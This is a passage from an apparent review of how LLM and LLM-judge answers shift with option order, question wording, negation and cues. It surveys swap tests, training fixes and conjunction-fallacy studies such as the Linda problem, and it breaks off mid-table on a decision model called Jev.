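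Larger models relied more on their own figures. The risk ratios alone are weak evidence for this, because the same gain in percentage points produces a higher ratio when a model's initial accuracy is low. But two further analyses support it. In the first, a simple statistical model that used only order, popularity and co-occurrence predicted the smallest models' choices better than those models' own figures did, but the figures became more predictive as model size increased. In the second, the researchers took questions on which the shortcuts and the figures had both favored the model's choice, and swapped the names. Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo2-7B often changed their answers as the new order predicted, while OLMo2-32B and Mistral-24B kept theirs in about four cases out of five.

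When three Qwen3 models could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before answering, the effect of order became negligible in the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions but remained decisive in the smallest. The three models' accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and agreement with their own figures rose by nearly as much.

In its written reasoning, the model sometimes seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to fit it. In other cases, the numbers changed. When asked directly, Qwen3-32B gave heights of 2,160 metres for Mount Davis and 1,686 metres for Grand Colombier. In its written reasoning, it gave about 1,482 and 1,547 metres, and correctly answered that Mount Davis is lower. The true heights are 979 and 1,534 metres.

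All of this evidence comes from comparisons of quantities, not of how likely two claims are. But the quantity questions had definite answers, and the models could often give the figures needed to answer them. A model usually has less information for judging which of two uncertain events is more likely, so there is little reason to expect a small model to be less sensitive to order on such questions.

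### Swap tests of LLM judges

Most swap tests have models compare the quality of written responses. Two 2023 studies, one by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues and one by Wang and colleagues, found position bias in LLM judges. GPT-4 tended to favour the first response and GPT-3.5 the second. More recent studies cover many more models and show how much the bias varies.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges from nine providers. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot replies, the net lean ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a much larger lean of 0.125. The researchers expected that three models designed to reason before answering would stay below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 0.094. The researchers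 suppressed the models' reasoning to keep the comparison even, so the experiment didn't test whether reasoning would have reduced the bias.

The study also reports flip rates for 17 of the judges on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a harder set whose labels reflect objective correctness. The table shows some of these results.

| Judge | Net lean, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
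|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

Minimax M2.7 and Qwen 3 8B flipped about equally often on MT-Bench, although Qwen's lean was almost ten times as large. Minimax would look nearly unbiased from its lean alone. Qwen's lean was more than half its flip rate, which is impossible in a simple two-option test. But MT-Bench allows ties, and the two measures came from separate runs, so the leans are more useful for comparing judges than as exact sizes. Qwen 3 8B also scored 0.992 out of 1 for reliability when the researchers repeated the same prompts, so a test that only repeated prompts would have made it look like the most dependable judge in the study.

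Flips were more common in *LLMAdBench* (2026), where eight judges compared responses that contained advertising. On average, the judges changed 31.4% of their decisions when the order of the responses was swapped, and the most consistent judge changed 24.4%.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, explain why one order is not enough to measure preference or position bias. In their model, the log-odds of choosing response A (the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's) equal a preference plus a position effect when A comes first, and the preference minus the position effect when A comes second. A single order gives one equation with two unknowns. With both orders, half the sum of the two log-odds is the preference, and half the difference is the position effect.

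Three judges compared pairs of summaries, with ties allowed. In most cases where the order changed the verdict, the judge chose whichever summary was listed second both times.

| Judge | Pairs affected by order | First place both times | Second place both times | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

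Their estimates of the position effect imply that, if two summaries were equally good and ties were excluded, DeepSeek would choose the one listed second about 55% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 76% and Claude Haiku 99%.

These leans don't carry over to other tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a net lean of only 0.041 on MT-Bench in the study by Norman and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini may even have leaned the other way in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026). That study used 29 questions from ten categories, with 50 comparisons per question in randomised order. The response labelled "A" won the majority on 21 of the 29 questions (72%) when GPT-4o-mini judged, and on 17 (59%) when GPT-4.1-mini did. Only the first result was statistically significant. Yagubyan also reports significant position effects on 24 individual questions for both judges. However, the paper uses "A" both for the response shown first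 and for one of the two fixed responses, so a preference for particular responses may account for part of the result. Its average "flip rate" of 13.6% is the share of repeated trials that disagreed with the majority, which is different from what a swap test measures.

*Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, 2025) also found that the direction of the bias varied by task. Four of the five models tested did better when the preferred answer to a general question came first. With persuasive arguments from an online forum, all five did better when the winning argument came second. In *The Format is the Filter* (2026), three judges graded the same kind of comparison, and DeepSeek and Qwen leaned slightly towards the second response while Nemotron leaned strongly towards the first. A model's bias on essays or summaries therefore doesn't reliably predict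 the size, or even the direction, of its bias in questions about likelihood.

### Architecture and training

One proposed cause is the causal mask, which in most language models lets each token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. Information at the start of a prompt can therefore affect everything after it. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) tested this by training models with and without the mask on sequences that favoured the beginning or the end. When the models had no other information about position, those with the mask showed a clear bias towards the first position. They could learn a bias towards the beginning from the training data, but not one towards the end.

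The mask can't be the whole explanation, because it should generally make models favour whatever comes first, and many don't. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) examined eight models before their training for text search. Decoder models, which normally use a causal mask, tended to favour later text, while encoder models mildly favoured earlier text. *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025) likewise found that position effects depend on the model and the language and are not always strongest at the beginning. Within a given model, though, the pattern can be very stable. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), the importance of early and recent words to each layer of four models hardly depended on the text, even when the researchers scrambled the words. This suggests that the pattern comes from the models themselves, though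 it could be a result of training as well as architecture. The study tested next-word prediction, not choices between two options.

Training can change which position a judge favours, even when the architecture stays the same. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes a judge that favoured the later response after initial fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, its rate of choosing the first response moved towards 50%. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared judges on a test of instruction-following. An existing judge, RRM-7B, scored 75.8 with the responses in one order and 29.6 in another. The paper's own judge, which was trained with the order randomised, had stable scores across orders. The two judges also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that randomising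 the order caused the stability.

Models could also learn the bias during training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in strong reward models, which score a model's replies during training, and warns that they could pass it on to the models they score. Labruna and colleagues suggest that a model trained on online debates might favour the second argument because, in those debates, a stronger argument often follows the weaker one it rebuts. This explanation would fit their forum results, but they didn't test it.

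The causal mask may give the start of a prompt some built-in advantage, but the reversals across tasks and the shifts during training suggest that training has a large influence on which position a model favours and how strongly.

### Do flips happen mainly near ties?

A defender of the models could argue that order matters only when two items are nearly equal, so that either answer is reasonable. Position bias would then make the ranking of close items unreliable but leave the broad ordering intact. For example, a model could fail to rank Monday against Tuesday and still reliably rank both above a day when delivery is very unlikely.

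The first-place bonus gives this reply some support. A model that always gives its likelier answer will change that answer when the order is swapped only if the gap between the two scores is smaller than the bonus. But the size of the bonus determines what counts as a near-tie. A bonus of 0.5 can overturn preferences with odds of up to about 1.6 to 1. The estimate for Claude Haiku 4.5 on summaries corresponds to a second-place bonus of 4.7, which can overturn odds of up to about 110 to 1.

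Labruna and colleagues tested this by varying how much information the models were given. They used questions in Italian, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, and first supplied a passage that contained the correct answer. With the passage, accuracy differed by only about two percentage points between the two orders for four of the five models. The fifth, Llama-3.1-8B, was 94% accurate when the correct answer came first and 85% when it came second. Without the passage, the gap grew to between 3 and 15 points for the other four models, two of which were more accurate when the correct answer came first and two when it came second. Llama's gap grew to 37 points, but more than a quarter of its replies in one order were invalid.

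Order effects were much larger for the forum arguments. Gemma-3-12B identified the winning argument 30% of the time when it came first and 82% when it came second, so it picked the second argument in 76% of prompts. The prompts did not include the original post, so the models judged two similar replies without knowing what they replied to.

A model can find two items hard to tell apart even when they differ greatly in fact. In the study by Norman and colleagues, the average flip rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, even though JudgeBench has objectively correct labels. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate judges on JudgeBench, flipped less there than on MT-Bench. This fits the idea that flips depend on how clearly a model can tell the items apart, and it means that a swap test on easy pairs can miss an order effect. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026)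 acknowledges that its own check, which compared responses from a stronger and a weaker model, could have missed a bias on closer pairs.

Shaik and colleagues tested more directly whether a judge's apparent certainty predicted its flips. They measured the gap between the scores the model gave the two possible verdicts just before it answered. Then they took one pair that flipped and one that didn't, and calculated how often the gap would correctly identify which had flipped. Guessing would be right half the time. Using the gap identified the right pair 74% of the time for Qwen3-8B but only 52% for Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the model's stated confidence, the lengths of the responses and the original choice raised Qwen's figure to 78% but didn't improve Llama's, which was 51%. A predictor trained on the models' internal activity did better, scoring between 62% and 85% across the four judges.

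Near-ties, as measured by the verdict scores, therefore explain only part of the flipping in these judges. But the scores may miss some near-ties, because the judges wrote brief reasoning before the verdict, and a score read after reasoning can make an uncertain choice look confident.

The comparisons of rivers and cities avoid this weakness, because the models' own figures show how far apart the items are. Lehmann and colleagues examined questions on which a model's figures and the shortcuts favored different answers. In 32-billion-parameter models, the gap between the two figures was about 0.79 standard deviations larger when the model followed its figures than when it followed the shortcuts. In 1-billion-parameter models, the gap was only about 0.04 standard deviations larger. The larger models thus used shortcuts mostly when their figures were close, as the near-tie reply predicts, while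 the smallest models were about as likely to use them when their figures were far apart.

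## Does the answer depend on how the question is worded?

A swap test changes the order of the claims but not the question. The results are harder to interpret when the question changes, because the new wording may mean something slightly different, in which case a different answer need not be a mistake. The table shows what an answer of "Monday" to "Which is more likely, a Monday or a Tuesday delivery?" implies for some related questions.

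| Change | Example | What consistency requires |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Which has the higher probability?" | The same answer, Monday |
| Opposite question | "Which is less likely?" | The other answer, Tuesday |
| Negated claims | "Which is more likely, that it won't come on Monday or that it won't come on Tuesday?" | "Won't come on Tuesday" |
| Negative question | "Isn't Monday more likely?" | Depends on how one reads "isn't" |
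| Different attitude | "Which day would you prefer to bet on?" | Nothing, without further assumptions |
| Added information | "The courier expects to come on Tuesday." | The answer may change if the courier is a good guide |

Only the first three rows describe pure rewordings, so a changed judgment is clearly a framing effect only in those rows. Ties are an exception even there. If a model assigns the two days equal probability but has to pick one, it can pick Monday both when asked which day is more likely and when asked which is less likely, without being inconsistent.

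Let *p* be the probability that the model picks Monday when asked which day is more likely, and *q* the probability that it picks Monday when asked which is less likely. Consistency requires *p* + *q* = 1. If *p* is 0.7 and *q* is 0.5, the sum is 1.2, so the model tends to favor Monday as an answer regardless of the wording.

When a rewording reverses what "yes" means, a consistent judge should reverse its answer, and researchers can easily mistake this for inconsistency. *JudgeSense* (2026) describes this fault in its own earlier design. One prompt asked whether a response contained factual errors, so "yes" meant the opposite of what it meant in the other prompts, and judges that answered correctly appeared inconsistent. Nearly identical apparent flip rates across all the judges suggested that the test was at fault. Other wordings are only approximate opposites. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias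 in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) notes that "approve" and "oppose" are not perfect logical complements, since a person can do neither.

### "Better" and "worse"

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, tested how ten models handled opposite questions. They measured three kinds of consistency, each on a scale from 0 to 100%:

- **Transitivity:** the share of randomly drawn groups of five items whose judgments contain no cycle
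- **Agreement under swapping:** the share of pairs on which the model chooses the same item in both orders
- **Agreement under negation:** the share of prompts on which the model reverses its choice when the question is reversed, for example from "better" to "worse"

The models compared the coherence of summaries (100 source texts with 16 summaries each), the relevance of documents to a query (21 queries with 20 documents each), and the order of events in 70 short stories. For the stories, the prompt asked whether one event happened later than another, and the reversed prompt asked whether it happened earlier. None of the tasks asked which of two claims was more likely. The table shows the results when the models answered without written reasoning.

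| Model | Transitivity, summaries | Swapping, summaries | Negation, summaries | Negation, documents | Negation, events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 88.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 | 78.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 86.6 | 59.3 | 84.0 | 76.9 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.0 | 76.1 | 48.9 | 79.1 | 63.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 95.1 | 59.9 | 51.2 | 82.1 | 76.9 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 87.8 | 52.8 | 74.1 | 86.5 | 80.8 |
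| Phi-3-mini | 92.8 | 66.9 | 75.1 | 39.4 | 73.3 |
| Phi-3-medium | 96.2 | 71.0 | 78.1 | 77.6 | 84.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.8 | 78.1 | 78.2 | 88.2 | 66.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.5 | 67.5 | 65.8 | 83.4 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-chat-v2 | 93.1 | 72.8 | 84.9 | 89.2 | 91.1 |

Random answers to a question and its negated version would be consistent half the time. Several results are close to that, and Phi-3-mini did worse than chance on documents, naming the same document as both the more relevant and the less relevant one in about 61% of prompts.

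The high transitivity scores are weaker evidence of consistent judgment than they appear, because the published algorithm always lists the lower-numbered item first and position bias alone could produce an ordering without cycles. Mistral-7B scored 95.1% for transitivity on summaries but made the same choice on only 59.9% of pairs when the items were swapped, so its ordering may depend heavily on position.

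Answering by position can also raise or lower the negation score. A model that always answers "A" scores 0%, while one that answers "A" to "which is better?" and "B" to "which is worse?" scores 100% without reading the summaries. Llama-2-13B seems to have behaved partly like the second model. It reversed its choice correctly in 84.0% of prompts, but its verdict changed under swapping on 40.7% of pairs. Together, these figures imply that in at least 24.7% of prompts the model was consistent under negation but not under swapping. A safer test would ask both questions in both orders and require all four answers to imply the same preference.

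Written reasoning didn't generally help. On summaries, it lowered transitivity for all ten models, from 93.1% to 79.4% for DeepSeek and from 88.3% to 42.6% for Llama-2-7B. Agreement under negation rose for five models and fell for five. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may apply a different standard in each comparison when they write out their reasoning. That is plausible for coherence, which people can judge in several ways, but a question about likelihood leaves less room for shifting standards. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a different pattern in later judges, which became less consistent when told to give a verdict without an explanation.

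### Training on reversed questions

Liu and colleagues also tried to remove the inconsistencies through training. Their method, REPAIR, starts from people's pairwise judgments, which are incomplete and sometimes contradictory. It scores each item by its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of comparisons that include it. It then ranks the items by score and generates a new set of comparisons that all fit the ranking. An optional last step adds the same comparisons with the question reversed.

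The researchers used 14,800 human comparisons of summaries and flipped 10% of the labels to simulate noise. REPAIR turned these into 30,900 consistent comparisons, or 61,800 counting the reversed questions. The researchers trained separate copies of Llama-3-8B on each version and tested them on 200 new examples.

| Training data | Agreement with people | Transitivity | Swapping | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
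| None | 64.3 | 81.1 | 70.2 | 63.8 |
| Noisy comparisons | 70.3 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 61.0 |
| REPAIR | 70.1 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 60.8 |
| REPAIR with reversed questions | 69.7 | 95.2 | 90.5 | 87.9 |

Even noisy training data greatly improved transitivity and agreement under swapping, but agreement under negation fell slightly unless the training included reversed questions. The same thing happened with document relevance, where only the reversed questions raised agreement under negation, from about 63% to 85.5%. A model can therefore learn to rank items consistently for "better" without learning what follows for "worse". But the test used the same kind of question as the training, so the model may have learned a rule for that wording rather than a general grasp of opposites.

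Newer and larger models handle opposite questions better, at least for quantities. When Lehmann and colleagues asked models to compare rivers, cities and other items, the models tended to be less accurate at picking the smaller item than the larger one. The gap shrank with model size and was negligible for Qwen3-32B. Larger models also gave the same answer more often across three paraphrases of a question. But equal accuracy on opposite questions doesn't guarantee consistent answers. A model that is right on 80% of pairs for each question could still give contradictory answers on up to 40% of them, if its mistakes fall on different pairs.

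Wording doesn't explain all the remaining inconsistency. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* used four wordings with the same meaning, and the models it tested still violated strong stochastic transitivity when wording and order were fixed.

### Yes, no and "is it not?"

An experimenter can also ask "Is Monday more likely than Tuesday?" and accept only "yes" or "no", but a model may favour one of those words. A model that always says "yes" will agree both that Monday is more likely than Tuesday and that Tuesday is more likely than Monday, which is a contradiction. Answering "no" to both questions is consistent if the two days are equally likely.

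The most relevant evidence comes from *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026), which tested 29 models on sentences containing words such as "probably" and "at least as likely as". In one type of problem, Ashwin is at least as likely as Savir to be at a party, and Savir is at least as likely to be there as not. By transitivity and the rule for negation, Ashwin is also at least as likely to be there as not. Averaged over all wordings, the models answered about 60% of these problems correctly. The problems test reasoning from comparisons given in the premises, so they don't measure whether a model's own judgments are consistent.

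Hasan and colleagues scored each model separately on questions where the answer was yes and questions where it was no, then used the lower score. Only nine models beat the 50% expected from guessing. The best, Gemma 4 31B, reached 67.5%. At the other extreme, Qwen3-0.6B accepted 99.7% of valid conclusions but rejected only 3% of invalid ones when the questions contained no negation.

The wording of positive questions made little difference, with average accuracy between 67.6% and 71.4% for all five forms. Negative questions varied much more.

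| Question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Is it true that…?" | 71.0% |
| "Is it false that…?" | 58.4% |
| "Is it incorrect that…?" | 56.0% |
| "Is it invalid to conclude that…?" | 48.8% |
| "Does it not follow that…?" | 29.2% |

The drop from "true" to "false" is a real failure, because the two questions are clear opposites. The result for "does it not follow?" is more doubtful. "Is it not correct that he'll come?" often means "He'll come, won't he?", so someone who answers yes is agreeing that he will. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity but count such a yes as wrong.

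Their own figures suggest that the strongest models adopt the everyday reading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% on questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 17.5% on the same questions with "not correct" or "not valid". If we score the second set by the everyday reading, its accuracy becomes 82.5%, slightly higher than on the unambiguous questions. The same change gives Claude Opus 4.7 about 79%, against 78.1% on the unambiguous questions. Most of the apparent collapse in these two models' scores therefore comes from a different but reasonable reading of the question. The researchers also turned reasoning off or down wherever they could, so the scores may understate what the models can do with more reasoning.

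A yes/no question also tends to put forward one claim as the candidate. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), a multilingual study of judgments about stories, separates three biases in models' answers. In plain questions, the models favoured "no" by an average of 11 percentage points, the term named in the question by 8, and the option listed second by 5. In negative questions, the preference for the named term almost disappeared, but the preference for the second option stayed about the same. *FramingQA* (2026) likewise reports that models answer inconsistently about the same fact depending on whether the question names the right answer or a wrong one. It attributes this inconsistency to models reasoning from a false assumption in the question. These are errors, because answering correctly includes rejecting that assumption.

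Models can also give inconsistent probabilities for a claim and its negation. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked models for the probability that a label applied to a text and the probability that it did not, which should add up to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, the sum differed from 1 by an average of 0.293 when the researchers used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token, and by 0.122 when the model wrote its probabilities out. With the first method, the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 cases. Li and colleagues also cite a study in which GPT-5 followed the rule almost perfectly.

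Such errors don't necessarily change a ranking. If a model gives every negated claim a probability 0.2 too low, it will still put "not on Monday" and "not on Tuesday" in the right order. But it could misorder a plain claim and a negated one, such as "on Monday" and "not on Tuesday".

### "More", "less" and "equal"

Using a word such as "more" in the prompt can also make a model more likely to give that word as its answer. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) wrote 300 pairs of arithmetic problems about two people, for example about how much each spent. The models had to say whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first's. Each problem came in 14 versions. Some had no cue word, while others had a question such as "Did Person A spend more?" or a statement such as "Person A often spends more" at the start or end of the prompt.

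The researchers measured how often each model answered "more", "less" or "equal" when that answer was wrong. Without a cue word, the most common error for most models was "more". When the framing came first, the rate of this error ranged from 26% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 93% for Qwen2.5-3B. Adding "more" raised the rate for most models, and adding "less" raised the rate of wrong "less" answers. The models rarely answered "equal" wrongly without a cue, but the rate reached 94% with one. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 were the least affected of the six models.

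The results for Claude Sonnet 3.7 don't fit a simple pull towards the cue word, however. These are its rates of wrong "more" answers.

| Cue | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 46% |
| Question with "more" | 20% | 20% |
| Statement with "more" | 28% | 25% |
| Question with "less" | 24% | 31% |
| Statement with "less" | 51% | 58% |

The statement with "less" produced by far the most wrong "more" answers. Shafiei and colleagues noticed this reversal in versions that described the second person by race or gender, and suggested that the model's associations with those groups might override the cue. But the figures above come from the standard version, which has no such descriptions. A simpler explanation is that the example cue describes the first person, while the answer describes the second. If Person A often spends less, the other person presumably spends more. The model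 would still be wrong, because the arithmetic determines the answer, but it would be responding to the cue's meaning rather than copying a word.

Some errors came from the scoring. When the models wrote free-form reasoning first, most error rates fell below 30%. When they had to put their reasoning and answer into a fixed format, they often solved the problem correctly but stated the result using the cue word, as in "Person A spends less than Person B". The scoring then recorded "less", although the right label for the second person was "more".

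No study has repeated this experiment with likelihoods. A similar pull could affect answers to "Is Monday more or less likely than Tuesday?", where "more" and "less" are possible answers. It would probably have less effect on "Which is more likely, Monday or Tuesday?", because the answer is a day and the cue word favours neither day.

### How likely is "unlikely"?

Replacing "likely" with "probable" or "unlikely" only rewords a question if the model interprets the words in compatible ways. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", into numbers from 0 to 100. Each model rated each expression ten times. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did in a review of 20 studies. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models rated at about 51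 and people at about 37.

If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their numbers would add up to 100. The models' averages for the two words fell 4.3 points short of that total, and people's fell 15 points short. For "probable" and "improbable", the shortfalls were 8.8 points for the models and 16 for people. The models gave higher numbers than people for both positive and negative words. The gap was about 2 points larger for negative words, but this difference was only borderline significant and disappeared when the models also had to explain their answers.

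The researchers then gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and asked separately what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Llama3-8B was off by an average of 27.7 points, worse than the 25 it would have averaged by always answering 50.

Such shifts in numbers don't by themselves change a comparison. A model that maps "unlikely" to 25% instead of 20% can still correctly identify the less likely of two events. The small models' failures are more worrying, because they suggest the words have no stable meaning for those models even in isolation. Petridis and colleagues left comparative phrases such as "more likely than" for future work.

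### Earlier questions and named sources

The prompt also includes anything that comes before the question. An experimenter might ask about Monday and Tuesday, then Tuesday and Wednesday, then Monday and Wednesday, all in one conversation. Earlier pairs could easily affect later answers, because the model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues, but no published experiment appears to have tested this for likelihood comparisons. The model could infer the third answer from the first two, which would remove cycles without showing that it had a stable ordering beforehand. It could also repeat a pattern from its earlier answers, such as always naming the first day. Asking each question in a new conversation avoids both problems.

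*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) makes a related comparison between two ways of showing a model an answer that competes with its earlier one. The competing answer appears either as a user's objection in a conversation or beside the model's own answer, with a request to pick the more accurate. The paper predicts that the model will accept the competing answer more readily in the conversation. The two answers are the same in both cases, so the format alone should not change which one the model judges more accurate. But a person's sincere disagreement can itself be evidence, so some movement towards the user's view could be reasonable.

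Naming a source can also change the verdict. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), LLM judges compared the quality of two responses before and after the better one received a cue of authority. The cue changed 7 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 14 for GPT-4o, but 29 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 31 for Sonnet 5.5 and 35 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Newer models are therefore no less sensitive to such cues, though they handle many rewordings better.

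For judgments of likelihood, the right response depends on how much the source knows. Suppose a model considers a parcel one and a half times as likely to arrive on Tuesday as on Monday, and the courier then forecasts Monday. If the courier is twice as likely to forecast Monday when the parcel will come on Monday as when it will come on Tuesday, Monday becomes the more likely day, by odds of 4 to 3, and the model should change its answer. An experiment could separate the use of evidence from mere deference by varying the source's reliability, since a forecast made by coin toss should not affect the model's judgment.

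## Do models rate "A and B" as more likely than "A"?

"A and B" implies "A", so it can't be more likely than "A". When one claim implies the other like this, an experimenter can mark an answer wrong without knowing anything about the world. A model that switches its answer about Monday and Tuesday may be unreliable, but the experimenter can't tell which answer is wrong from logic alone, because either day could be more likely.

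Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known test of this kind, the Linda problem, in 1983. They described Linda as a single, outspoken and very bright 31-year-old. She had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants then judged the probability of several statements, including these three:

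- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is active in the feminist movement.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

The third statement can't be more likely than the first. Imagine 1,000 women who fit the description. If 50 are bank tellers and 40 of those are also active feminists, the first statement is true of 50 women and the third of only 40. The general rule is

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B),

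and the last term can't be negative. The two statements can tie, but only if there is no chance that Linda is a bank teller who isn't active in the movement.

Most people mistakenly rate "A and B" as more likely than "A", an error called the conjunction fallacy. According to *Approaching Bounded Rationality*, 85% of Tversky and Kahneman's participants ranked "feminist" as most likely, "feminist bank teller" second and "bank teller" last. *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI* reports that the error persisted when participants rated each statement from 1 to 9. "Feminist bank teller" averaged 5.6 and "bank teller" 3.5, and 82% of participants committed the fallacy.

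### A ranking without cycles can still be wrong

The popular ranking is transitive. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 fit it, and a model that always chose in line with it would pass every test for cycles. But the ranking breaks the entailment rule, because "feminist bank teller" implies "bank teller" and so cannot be more likely.

Ranking "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" is inconsistent with both probability theory and possibility theory, the rival way of ranking claims that Snow discusses. In possibility theory, "bank teller" is as credible as the more credible of "feminist bank teller" and "bank teller who isn't a feminist", so it can't rank below either. A model that commits the conjunction fallacy may still have a stable ordering of the claims, but at least part of that ordering reflects something other than likelihood, such as how well each claim fits a description.

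### Early results, from ChatGPT to o1

The first experiments used models that are now several generations old, but they revealed a problem that still affects newer studies, which is that the models may have been trained on text about Linda. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (Suri, Slater and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT consistently chose the feminist bank teller in initial trials. One of the researchers posted this on social media, and the next day ChatGPT gave the right answer. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have corrected the error through training on human feedback, but the timing alone is weak evidence for that.

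They then wrote a new problem about a woman with long hair and a colourful coat who sits reading in a café, and asked whether she was more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, chose the conjunction in 18 of 20 trials, each in a new chat. Ten of 20 human participants did the same.

A slight bias could produce this result, because the two options are almost equally likely. The woman is already reading, so she very probably likes to read. The prompt also listed the conjunction second, and GPT-3.5 tended to favour the second response when it acted as an LLM judge.

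By April 2024, chatbots could easily solve the original puzzle. Peruchini and Teixeira (2024), in *Analyzing Large language models chatbots*, gave the two-option version to ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini 68 times each. They also wrote a new puzzle about Mary, a 22-year-old student of natural sciences who is vegetarian, loves jogging and has three dogs. The options were that Mary is a waitress, or that Mary is a waitress and is active in the environmental cause. They randomized the order of the options and stated in the prompt that this was a probability test.

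| Chatbot | Correct on Linda | Correct on Mary |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 98.5% | 42.6% |
| Gemini | 92.6% | 58.8% |

Despite its drop, Gemini clearly chose the conjunction in only about 9% of its answers about Mary. The researchers classed another 32.4% as inconclusive, for example because Gemini called the options equally likely, which doesn't break the entailment rule.

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, investigated which features of a puzzle affect the answer. They gave nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, pairs of puzzles that had the same logic but differed in one feature. If a model solves *b* puzzles only in the original version and *c* only in the changed version, the test statistic is

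*z* = (*c* − *b*) / √(*c* + *b*).

With *b* = 30 and *c* = 60, for example, *z* is about 3.2, which would rarely happen by chance. Three of the changes involved conjunctions.

| Change | Example | Number of puzzles | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a fitting detail with an irrelevant one | Kai, who is passionate about his cultural heritage, learns the ukulele instead of joining cultural preservation groups | 400 | Rose in almost all tests |
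| Rename the person in a worked example | "Linda" becomes "Bob" | 500 | Fell in all models |
| Replace a celebrity with an ordinary name | "Taylor Swift" becomes "Lauren" | 100 | Rose in all tests |

The name changed from "Linda" to "Bob" only in a solved example before the question. The example still demonstrated the same rule, so the models must have benefited from the familiar name. Accuracy also rose when the prompt gave hints such as the name of the fallacy. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the models relied on superficial patterns rather than reasoning.

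In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Malek, Ge and colleagues reported a different mistake by o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. They added to Linda's description that she is active in the feminist movement, then asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the feminist movement. The second option is certain because the description states it. But o1 identified the question as a version of the Linda problem, explained the rule about conjunctions and chose the bank teller. The rule doesn't apply here, since neither option is a conjunction. Evidently, a model can produce the standard answer and explanation without comparing the options it was given.

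The altered Linda problem was one of 97 "unpuzzles", well-known puzzles that people had edited to make the answer obvious. The o1 model solved 86.7% of the originals but only 59.8% of the unpuzzles. For 64 of the unpuzzles, the researchers also made versions with the same logic but a new setting. All the models did better on these versions, with o1 improving by 9 percentage points. The researchers take this as further evidence of memorisation.

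The way they selected the puzzles probably exaggerates both gaps. They told puzzle writers to try another edit if the first didn't fool large models. For the new settings, they instead kept a puzzle only if the model that had rewritten it could solve it.

### Jev: 500 right, then 500 wrong

The starkest contrast comes from Jev, a decision model made by TypeSafe. Jev takes a question with a fixed set of options and returns a probability for each one, rather than writing text. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev the original conjunction task and an edited version, and collected 250 responses for each order of the options.

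| Version | Position of correct option | Correct responses | Average probability of correct option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | First | 250 of 250 | 93.6% |
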